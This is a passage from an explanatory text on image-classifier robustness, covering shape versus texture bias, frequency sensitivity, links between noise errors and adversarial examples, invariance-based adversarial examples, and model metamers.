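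Photographs contain less obvious shortcuts, such as texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports results for BagNets, networks that add up evidence from small patches and cannot relate distant parts of an image. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, a BagNet had the correct label among its top five answers for 70.0% of ImageNet's validation photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A patch of that size can show fur but not the outline of a dog. An ordinary network could therefore classify many photographs correctly from texture alone, and its clean accuracy would not reveal this.

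Fur, unlike a collar, is a property of dogs. But people recognize objects mainly by shape, so a classifier's heavy reliance on texture would still count against the cue claim. Researchers have tested for this reliance by making two cues conflict and by removing one cue at a time, and the two methods have led to opposite conclusions.

### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues made images in which shape and texture belong to different categories. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, such as elephant skin or a mass of bottles. The photographs came from 16 categories, including dog, cat and elephant. They kept only pictures that all four networks labelled correctly. They then combined these into 1,280 cue-conflict images using a style-transfer program, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One image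 has a cat's outline and an elephant's skin, like the picture Firestone mentions.

Ten people and the four networks then named the images. Each person saw an image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons, with instructions that favoured neither cue. The measure, called shape bias, counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

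If a network names the shape on 20 images, the texture on 60 and something else on another 20, its shape bias is 20/80, or 25%. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. When the researchers told another ten people to ignore the shapes and name the textures, they still tended to name the shapes.

Geirhos and colleagues had also tested silhouettes and edge drawings, which remove most of the texture. The networks did much worse than people on both, but networks tend to do badly on any unfamiliar kind of picture, so the missing texture may not have been the cause. The researchers gave more weight to the conflict images because they look more like ordinary photographs.

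### Repainting the training set

Geirhos and colleagues restyled all of ImageNet to test whether the preference for texture comes from the network's design or from its training images. Each photograph in Stylized-ImageNet has the surface style of a randomly chosen painting, so a dog may have the brushstrokes of a landscape. Texture no longer predicts the label, but the overall shape usually does. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, so the design allows a network to use shape.

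The effect on corruption scores was less simple.

| Training images for ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | mCE on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 76.7% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.18% | 77.3% |
| Both | 74.59% | 69.3% |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.72% | 73.8% |

The network trained only on repainted images, which had a shape bias of 81%, had a slightly worse mCE than the ordinary one. It did better on noise (a corruption error of 71.2% for Gaussian noise, against 79.8%) and much worse on defocus blur (88.8% against 74.7%). It was 16 points less accurate on clean photographs, so it lost far less accuracy to corruption than the ordinary network, and relative mCE would overstate its robustness. Training on both sets of images gave the lowest mCE.

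Geirhos and colleagues attribute the improvement to greater reliance on shape, which noise and snow disturb less than they disturb texture. Training on varied styles could also help for other reasons. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* cites a counterexample by Mummadi and colleagues, whose training method raised shape bias without improving robustness to common corruptions. In a comparison by Mintun and colleagues, the gain from stylized training shrank by two thirds on ImageNet-C-bar. This also suggests that shape doesn't fully explain the gain, because a network that had switched to shape should have kept more of its advantage there, at least on corruptions that leave the outline visible.

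### Problems with the conflict images

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise three objections to the experiment's design. The "texture" in a conflict image also contains colour and pieces of outline, so a network that answers "clock" may have recognised a small clock face. The texture also covers the background, so it takes up a larger area than the shape. Finally, the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

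Independent evidence supports the objection about backgrounds. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested networks on the images with the texture around the object masked out, which left the shape unchanged. Shape-bias scores still rose, and for ordinary networks the rise was about as large as the one stylized training produces on the standard images. A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues fits this result. When they filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, the networks' preference for texture was weaker, though people still chose shape more often.

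Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to the shape bias score itself. A network that names the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that names the shape on 80% and the texture on 20%, although the second recognises ten times as many shapes and textures. The score also depends on which labels the networks can choose from. Across many ImageNet-trained convolutional networks, average accuracy on the conflict images was 4% for shape and 21% for texture when the networks could give any label, which corresponds to a shape bias of 16%. When the same networks had to choose from a preselected list, their average accuracy on the same images was 20% for shape and 30% for texture, which corresponds to a shape bias of 40%.

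Kim and colleagues also asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures in separate tasks. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, people scored 0.73 for the shapes in the conflict images and only 0.29 for the textures. People may therefore have preferred shape partly because they could not recognise some of the textures. But if networks can identify textures that people cannot, they are still using information that people do not use.

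### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues instead weaken one cue in an ordinary photograph and record what share of its original accuracy a network keeps. They disrupt global shape by cutting the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They suppress texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and remove colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs from 16 categories, and this time the people chose from written names.

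| Share of original accuracy kept | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

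The basic ResNet-50 kept almost 80% of its accuracy when images had little texture, but only 28% when they were cut into small pieces and shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the shape of an ear or a paw, and have no built-in bias towards texture. Better training removed much of ResNet-50's weakness without changing its design, and CLIP's results were closest to people's in every column of the table.

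The comparison between columns is weaker than it looks because the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Even a network that used both cues equally would probably show a larger drop after the shuffle. The shuffle also creates sharp edges between pieces, which the researchers acknowledge could mislead a network by themselves.

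Comparing people and networks within a column avoids this problem, since both saw the same altered images. People lost 2% of their accuracy when texture was suppressed, while the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%. When local shape was disrupted, people lost 24% and the network lost 72%. The network therefore depended on both cues more than people did, and the difference was proportionally larger for texture. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's title, but it fits the narrower claim that such a network doesn't use texture alone.

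### Why conflict and removal can disagree

A conflict test measures which cue determines a network's output when two cues indicate different categories, whereas a removal test measures how much the network needs a cue. Suppose a network gives a category 2 points for the right shape and 3 for the right texture, and no other category scores above 1. If a photograph of a dog loses its texture, "dog" still wins with 2 points, so the removal test finds no reliance on texture. An image with a dog's shape and an elephant's texture scores 2 for "dog" and 3 for "elephant", so the network classifies every such image by its texture and has a shape bias of zero.

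Both results are valid. The network can recognise ordinary dogs without the texture of their fur, but it goes by fur rather than shape whenever the two indicate different animals. This preference counts against the cue claim, because people go by shape. The choice of photographs can widen the gap between the results. Burgert and colleagues mostly used images that a ResNet-50 had labelled with the highest confidence, and these probably contain several cues that are each enough to identify the object.

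The two groups also distinguish shape from texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as any region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a photograph full of bottles is a bottle texture. Burgert and colleagues would count the contour of each bottle as local shape. Despite this difference, both experiments suggest that older networks rely more than people do on local detail, such as surface patterns and the contours of small parts.

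Kim and colleagues propose replacing the conflict images with REFINED-BIAS, which tests shape on ten categories that people know mainly by shape, such as clocks, and texture on ten that they know by texture, such as strawberries. A network can give any of its usual labels, and the score for each cue depends on how high the correct label ranks. People agreed almost perfectly on the shapes (0.98) and well on the textures (0.80). Scoring the cues separately avoids the problem with the ratio. But because the test uses different categories for each cue, it cannot show whether a network that recognises clocks by shape still recognises dogs by fur.

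### Coarse patterns and fine ones

Fine texture is part of a broader property of images called spatial frequency. Any photograph is the sum of many striped patterns of different widths, directions and strengths. Wide stripes have a low frequency and carry gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground. Narrow stripes have a high frequency and carry fine detail, such as single hairs and crisp edges. The Fourier transform calculates the strength of each pattern, and in photographs the low frequencies are by far the strongest.

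A low-pass filter keeps only the wide stripes and a high-pass filter only the narrow ones. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on severely filtered ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was above 30% with low-pass filtering that made the pictures look like blobs of colour. It reached 50% with high-pass filtering, although people could see almost nothing in those pictures. Like the non-robust features in the relabelling experiments, this fine detail predicts labels without being visible to people. The result does not show how much a network uses this detail when the rest of the photograph is present.

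To measure that, Yin and colleagues built a sensitivity map. They add one striped pattern at a time to the test images and record the error rate:

$$\tilde X_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here $U_{i,j}$ is a striped pattern with an L2 norm of 1, $v$ sets its strength, and $r$ is +1 or −1 at random. The position $(i,j)$ sets the width and direction of the stripes. Plotting the error rate at every position gives a map, with results for the widest stripes at the centre and the narrowest at the edges.

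On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network made many errors for all but the widest stripes. Adversarial training and training with Gaussian noise both greatly reduced the errors for narrow stripes but slightly increased them for the very widest. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) calculate a similar sensitivity from a network's gradient and find that it depends on the dataset and the network's design as well as the training method.

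### Why training on noise hurts in fog

The map helps explain an odd pattern in corruption scores. The table shows Yin and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10-C, with accuracy averaged over five severity levels. The AutoAugment network was trained without the brightness and contrast edits normally included in the method.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
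|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 94% | 87% | 97% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% | 78% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 80% | 76% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 95% |
| Contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% | 95% |

Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency. Photographs are weak at high frequencies, so noise swamps their fine detail first, and a network trained on noise does better if it ignores that detail and relies on broad patterns. Adversarial training has a similar effect. Blur also alters mainly fine detail, so these networks classify blurred images well. Fog and reduced contrast instead change the broad patterns that these networks depend on.

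Yin and colleagues checked this by adding noise made only of very wide stripes. The ordinary network then had less than half the error rate of the other two. With noise made of narrow stripes, the order reversed. They also put a low-pass filter in front of a network, which raised its accuracy on glass blur from 57% to 88% and lowered it on fog from 90% to 82%.

Frequency does not fully explain the results. The researchers trained a network on "fog noise", which had the same average strength at each frequency as the fog corruption. At the highest severity, the network's accuracy on the fog corruption itself was 46%, compared with 74% for an ordinary network. They suspect that a network can learn to ignore fine detail with fairly little loss of accuracy, but cannot ignore the broad patterns, which carry most of the information in a photograph.

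This pattern also affects how to interpret average scores. Adversarial training raised mean accuracy over all corruptions from 77% to 81%, but its mCE was 108%, worse than the ordinary network's 100%. The mCE here divides by the ordinary network's errors, which are rare in fog, so the increase in fog errors from 10% to 27% counts as a corruption error of 273%. A person who sees a dog through noise also sees it through fog, so a network that improves on noise and gets worse on fog has changed which part of the image it depends on. Neither mean accuracy nor mCE would show this change on its own.

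Even the gain on noise can be narrow. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained an ImageNet network on Gaussian noise and tested it on the strongest noise in ImageNet-C. It was 57% accurate on images with freshly added noise and 10% accurate on the published files, which differ only by light JPEG compression that people can hardly see.

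### From errors in noise to nearby errors

Ford and colleagues also found a connection between the corruption test and the adversarial test. The connection follows from simple geometry if the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near a photograph, as it is for the multiply-and-add classifier.

Let $d$ be the L2 distance from the photograph to the boundary, and let $w$ be a direction of length 1 pointing straight at it. Gaussian noise adds to each of the $n$ pixel values an independent random amount $\eta_i$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary can cause an error, and that part is

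$$w \cdot \eta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\eta_i.$$

A weighted sum of independent normal values is normal too. Its variance is $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2$, which equals $\sigma^2$ because $w$ has length 1, so the number of pixels drops out. The classifier makes an error when this part exceeds $d$. If $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal value falls below $t$, the error rate in noise, $\mu$, and the distance are therefore

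$$\mu = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right), \qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Suppose the error rate is 1% under noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, the nearest error is 2.33 standard deviations away, or 0.23.

The noise itself is much longer than that. Its squared length is a sum of $n$ terms that average $\sigma^2$, so its typical length is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. This is about 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and about 39 for an image of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528. For the larger image, the nearest error is about 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy, even though the model classifies 99% of noisy copies correctly. A change of 0.23 spread evenly over that image would move each value by about 0.15 of a brightness step.

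The same formula shows that adversarial robustness requires a very low error rate on noisy images. For the nearest error to be more than 0.5 away, the usual L2 limit for CIFAR-10, a classifier with a flat boundary can misclassify at most about one in 3.5 million noisy copies of an image.

Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the prediction still held. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced 1% errors and used PGD to look for the nearest error. On several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most images lay close to the predicted line, but there were exceptions. For a photograph of a panda, noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 produced the answer "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, which predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. An attack found one at 0.189, but it also found an "indri" error at only 0.024.

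### Are adversarial examples to be expected?

In the discussion that Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues collected, two respondents used this result to argue that adversarial examples are not mysterious. They argued that a model that misclassifies noisy images should also misclassify some images very close to the originals, so researchers should stop treating small, deliberately chosen changes as a special problem and test many more kinds of change. Ilyas and colleagues agreed about the wider tests and added that the two accounts are compatible, because reliance on non-robust features could itself cause errors on noisy images.

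This argument makes adversarial examples less surprising, because a classifier can have an error 0.23 away from a photograph without a strangely shaped boundary or any special ignorance of dogs. A more general theorem does not assume a flat boundary. If a classifier mislabels a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. This holds for any fixed way of labelling images, so it would also hold for the labels of a person who misread 1% of the noisy copies.

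But the theorem concerns distances from noisy copies, and applying it to the original photograph still requires a roughly flat boundary. Ford and colleagues describe a network for handwritten digits that doesn't follow the rule. Adversarial training made it resistant to small changes, yet its accuracy in strong Gaussian noise was 78.2%, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. Other researchers had found that such a network can resist small changes by turning every pixel into plain black or white, which works for this dataset but has nothing to do with recognising digits. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's errors were also farther away than predicted from its noise results.

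The relation gives the distance to the nearest error from the error rate in noise, but it doesn't explain why a network makes those errors. The network might rely on fur texture, on invisible detail or on overlapping internal features. The relation also doesn't cover fog or contrast, where adversarial training made results worse.

Ford and colleagues tested several defences that only hid the gradient from attacks, and none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. If a model has high accuracy under adversarial attack but no gain in accuracy in noise, a tester has reason to suspect that the attack was weak.

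### Forty-eight networks compared

If a robustness score measured shape use, networks that rely more on shape should score better. Gavrikov and Keuper tested this in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* with 48 ResNet-50s that differ only in how they were trained, all without extra data. Earlier studies had compared networks with different designs, which can affect both shape bias and robustness.

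For each network, they measured shape bias on the conflict images and how much of its accuracy it kept on photographs with only low or only high frequencies. They also measured the band of frequencies where noise most disrupts recognition, which is wider in networks than in people. They compared these measurements with accuracy on four groups of tests: ordinary ImageNet photographs, corrupted or difficult ones, renditions such as sketches, and PGD attacks.

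No single measure correlated with good results on all four of ordinary photographs, corrupted images, renditions and adversarial attacks. Shape bias had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on ordinary photographs, so the networks most like people in this respect tended to do worst there. It did not explain results on corrupted images. When the adversarially trained networks were excluded, shape bias correlated only with results on renditions, and only moderately. That correlation makes sense because a cartoon dog has no real fur. Among the adversarially trained networks, those with a shape bias of about 50% did best on attacks and renditions, and those with a higher bias did worse.

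Networks that could use high frequencies tended to do better on all the tests except adversarial attacks, although people can barely see such detail. Even the best of these networks recognised only 9% of the high-pass photographs on average. Gavrikov and Keuper suspect that the networks' use of high frequencies may reflect shortcuts in the datasets.

Reliance on broad patterns also differed from reliance on shape. The network trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81% and kept 56% of its accuracy on low-pass photographs, while the ordinary network had a shape bias of 21% and kept 63%. A low-pass photograph of a dog preserves the colour of the grass as well as the dog's rough outline.

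These are correlations, and the adversarially trained networks in the sample were very similar to one another, so the results do not rule out that shape use helps in some setting. The study's measure of shape bias also comes from the conflict images and has the problems that Burgert and Kim describe, so a better measure might correlate more strongly. For now, a good corruption score is weak evidence that a network uses shape, and a gain in robust accuracy may come with more shape use, less use of fine detail, or both.

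Testing whether a network recognises dogs by their shape requires images in which a dog's shape and fur texture conflict, with the texture confined to the animal. The tester should report how often the network's label matches the shape and how often it matches the texture, with all its usual labels available. Photographs of the same dogs with the fur smoothed away would then show whether the network needs the texture or only relies on it more than shape when both are present.

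## Testing whether the model's category is too wide

A robustness test counts a changed answer as an error, so it cannot detect a model that keeps answering "dog" when the picture no longer shows one. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same label for every image, like the one that answered "goldfish" to everything and had a perfect relative mCE. No attack can change its answer, but its low clean accuracy reveals the fault. A model with a milder form of the fault can label ordinary photographs correctly and still get a high robustness score.

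The boundary claim requires a model to keep the label "dog" while people still see a dog, and to drop it when they don't. A model can fail the second requirement by applying the label to a picture that has turned into something else, such as a cat, or to one that shows nothing at all.

### Different pictures with identical scores

Researchers call the first kind of failure an invariance-based adversarial example. The term comes from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018). Jacobsen's team built an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards. Its last layer has as many values as the input image, but only 1,000 of them, the class scores, determine the label. The team combined the class scores from one photograph with the remaining values from another, then ran the network backwards to produce an image. This image looked much like the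 second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 classes.

The network classified clean images about as well as ResNet-18, with an error of 29.5%. A standard ResNet-152, which cannot be run backwards, showed the same weakness when the team used gradients to adjust images until their class scores nearly matched.

These changes had no size limit, so they don't conflict with a good robustness score. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) add that an unlimited search is too easy, because a single photograph of a cat that the model mistakes for a dog would count as an altered version of every dog photograph. They therefore looked for changes that alter an image's true category but stay within the epsilon of an ordinary robustness test.

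### Turning one digit into another

Let $f$ be the model and $O$ the label that people give. For an image $x$ that the model labels correctly, an altered image $x^*$ is an invariance-based adversarial example if

$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad O(x^*) \neq O(x), \qquad \lVert x^* - x\rVert \le \epsilon,$$

and people still see some category in it. Robust accuracy rewards this failure. Suppose a permitted change can turn 10 of 100 test images into another category. A model that follows people changes its answer on those ten, so it scores at most 90%. A model that scores 100% must be wrong about all ten altered pictures.

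Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, the only dataset on which models resisted large changes. It consists of handwritten digits, which their program alters without using the classifiers being tested. To change an 8, the program searches the training images of other digits for the closest match, and may rotate, shift, stretch or slant each one first. If the closest match is a 3, the program finds the pixels that differ strongly, groups them into patches, and copies different combinations of patches into the 8. A separate network estimates how convincing each result is as a 3. This version of the program limits the number of changed pixels, known as the L0 norm, and its successful examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

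For the L-infinity norm, the program moves every pixel towards its value in the matching digit, by at most epsilon. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, an epsilon of 0.4 lets a stroke found only in the original digit fade to 0.6, and one found only in the matching digit brighten to 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor, within the same limits.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. They all agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of people gave the same new label.

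| Alteration | Share of digits that people renamed |
|---|---|
| L0, by program | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by program | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by program | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

At a limit of 0.4, which researchers had used in robustness tests, a person with an image editor could turn most digits into different ones.

### Robust and ordinary models on the renamed digits

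The table below compares three models. Robust accuracy comes from the usual test, which counts the original label as correct. Agreement is the share of the program's relabelled digits to which the model gave the same new label as people did. Binary-ABS is a published defence that turns every pixel black or white before classifying the image.

| Model | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement at 0.4 |
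|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

The ordinary network fails every standard attack but agrees with people most often here. An unstable network could change its answer without recognising the new digit, but it would then rarely pick the right label from the other nine, so 51% is well above chance. The percentages at 0.3 come from few images, since the program changed people's answer on only 21 of 100 digits.

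Binary-ABS fails in this way because it converts every pixel to black or white at a threshold of 0.5. At an epsilon of 0.4, white pixels stay at 0.6 or above and black pixels at 0.4 or below, so the conversion undoes the change. This makes the model robust, but it also removes the new digit before classification. Jacobsen and colleagues show a 1 and a 4 that look clearly different to people but become identical after this step.

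Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of models with epsilons from 0 to 0.4. The larger the epsilon, the less often the model's labels for the renamed digits matched people's. Even models that resisted only changes below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary model.

Certification does not help either. One published model came with a proof of at least 87% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.4. On all 100 of the program's digits at that limit, including those that people had not renamed, its label matched the original label 96% of the time and people's labels 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 hand-made digits, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the answer stays the same, which is the wrong behaviour when the digit has changed.

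### Why too large an epsilon forces errors

These failures follow from the test's own definition. For an image $x$ with label $y$, let $\epsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change after which people see a different category:

$$\epsilon^*(x) = \min\{\lVert\delta\rVert : O(x+\delta) \text{ is a category other than } y\}$$

If epsilon is at least this large, the permitted images include one that people would rename, and a model that is fully robust at $x$ must get it wrong. A smaller epsilon avoids this but leaves out large, harmless changes. In one of the paper's examples, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. Shifting the same 3 sideways might change 60 pixels but leave it a 3. A limit of 60 pixels would cover the shift, but would also require the model to call the 5 a 3. A limit of 19 would not cover the shift. No limit can include the shift and exclude the 5, because the number of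 changed pixels does not measure what matters to people.

A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as perfect classification. A perfect measure would place any two images of the same category closer to each other than either is to an image of another category. A program could then store one example of each category and label every new image correctly by finding the closest example.

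Models can ignore a change of digit and still do well on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to "overly robust" features, which predict the label in the dataset but persist even when an image is changed enough to alter its category. In MNIST, for instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, because the digits are all centred, straightened and drawn in a similar way. The red collar was an invented example of such a feature. When the researchers also rotated and shifted the digits during adversarial training, models agreed with people more often, but those trained to resist large changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

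The argument also applies to photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an image with a pineapple. They then added random noise with the same L2 norm as that replacement to the original image, and it changed nothing that people would notice. They also cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people on CIFAR-10. It remains unclear whether attacks at the usual limit of 8/255 also change what people see.

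### Attacked photographs that people rename

They do for some images, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The team's best CIFAR-10 model had 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 assigned one of the ten classes to each of the 2,629 attacked images that the model got wrong, and marked their confidence as low or high. The three people later labelled the unaltered versions too.

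An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of four people labelled it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong label, so the attack had apparently created a picture of something else. One of the paper's examples has the label "horse" but looks like a dog. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

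Invalid images limit how high a model should score. A model that labelled every valid image correctly and none of the invalid ones would score 92.7%. Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate for people is slightly lower, at 90.46%, because people also mislabelled some valid images. People gave the correct label for about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images, 25 percentage points lower than for the unaltered versions. The estimate assumes that they would label all the other images correctly.

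| Images counted | Best model | People (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.71% | 90.46% |
| Without the 727 invalid images | 79.49% | 96.46% |

Leaving out the invalid images therefore hardly changes the gap between the model and people. About 17 points remain, and people can still recognise most of the pictures behind those errors. Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted that robust accuracy would level off at about 90% as models and training data grew. This agrees with the estimate for people, but the prediction is a long extrapolation and the estimate depends on three raters from the same team.

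When an image misled people too, the test marks the model wrong for agreeing with them. Lorenz and colleagues suggested that AutoAttack pushes images across class boundaries, but they had no human evidence. These images provide it, at least for attacks on a very robust model. Earlier work that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that attacks on robust networks are more likely to mislead people.

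Nobody checked the 7,371 attacked images that the model labelled correctly. If an attack turned one of them into a different animal, the test still counted the model's original label as correct. AutoAttack searches for changes that alter the model's answer, so it is unlikely to find many such images. Counting them would require a search like Tramèr's.

### Images that a network treats as a photograph's equal

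The second kind of failure involves unrecognisable pictures. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made such pictures, called model metamers, from the network's hidden values. A model metamer differs from a photograph but produces almost the same values at a chosen layer. The term comes from the study of colour vision, where metamers are lights that differ physically but look the same to people.

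To make a metamer, the researchers record a photograph's hidden values at one layer of the network. They then start from an image of random noise and adjust its pixels by gradient descent until its hidden values at that layer match. The values in every later layer then match too, and the network gives both images the same label. Feather and colleagues discarded metamers that did not match well or did not get the same label. Ilyas and colleagues used nearly the same step to build their "robust" dataset, but started from other photographs instead of noise.

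People saw each metamer briefly and chose one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They could recognise metamers made from early layers, but their accuracy fell with each later stage and was close to chance at the last ones. Many of the late metamers looked like noise. This happened with all ten of the standard networks in the first experiments, including some trained on much larger datasets, and with networks trained without labels. Training on Stylized-ImageNet made no difference, so a greater preference for shape did not stop networks from classifying noise-like images as objects.

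Adding a "none of these" option to the fixed list of labels would not help a network tell this noise from a dog if the option used the hidden values of the matched layer. The option would receive almost the same values from the noise as from the dog photograph, so it could not reject one and accept the other. The match is also direct evidence about the representation claim, because a late state that is the same for a dog and for noise represents something much wider than dogs.

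### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training made metamers much easier for people to recognise, but training on random changes of the same size did not. For every model, metamers from late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs. Penalising rough, noisy patterns while making metamers for an ordinary network also helped, but less than adversarial training.

A robustness score is a poor substitute for the metamer test, however, because more robust models did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision models, the rank correlation between robustness and metamer recognisability was 0.73, but this mostly reflected the difference between adversarially trained models and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained models, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two versions of AlexNet that were about equally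 robust. One blurred its hidden values slightly before discarding detail, and the other began with filters modelled on the brain's visual cortex. People recognised metamers from the first version much more often.

Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people could not recognise. Each network seems to have its own peculiarities, which is also why images built to make two models disagree can be informative.

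These results are consistent with the experiments with digits, in which robust models had the wider categories, because the two tests use images at different distances from the training images. Adversarial training extends the label "dog" to a region around every dog photograph, and this region may include pictures of other things if epsilon is too large. Far from any photograph, the same training seems to make the model reject some of the noise that an ordinary network would accept.

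### Sampling everything that a network calls a dog

Metamers match a particular photograph. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, instead study all the images that a network confidently assigns to a class. If $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$ for an image $x$ with $D$ numbers between 0 and 1, this set is

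$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}.$$

Salvatore and colleagues call the set of images that a network assigns to a class the network's perceptual manifold for that class. The set is far too large to list, so they draw samples from it. Each sample starts as an image of random noise. For the class "dog", a program changes the pixels to raise the probability the network gives to "dog", resets any pixel value outside the allowed range to the nearest limit, and repeats until the probability passes 0.9. They collected up to a million samples per class and measured how the samples were spread.

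Their main measure is the participation ratio. Any collection of images varies more in some directions than in others. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ are the variances along the collection's perpendicular main directions, then

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

For images of three pixels, variances of 5, 5 and 0 give a ratio of $10^2/(25+25) = 2$, because the images vary equally in two directions. Variances of 9, 1 and 0 give $10^2/(81+1) \approx 1.2$, because almost all the variation is in one direction. The maximum is 3, which occurs when all three variances are equal.

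The second measure, two nearest neighbours (2NN), estimates dimension from small neighbourhoods. For each image, it divides the distance to the second-closest image by the distance to the closest. In a set with $d$ dimensions, half of these ratios should be below $2^{1/d}$, which is 2 for one dimension, 1.07 for ten and 1.001 for 500. Ratios closer to 1 therefore give a higher estimate. The method needs an enormous number of samples when $d$ is large, so its results for networks are only lower bounds.

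| Network | Numbers per image | Network's set, participation ratio | Network's set, 2NN | Photographs, participation ratio | Photographs, 2NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Most robust, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 | about 10 | about 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | at least 412 | 10 | 21 |
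| CLIP, scenes such as bedrooms | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 | about 20 | about 45 |

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks accept exponentially more images than people do, since volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. They also think this causes adversarial examples. If the set for "cat" nearly fills the space of images, every photograph of a dog lies close to it, and a small change is enough to move the photograph into that set.

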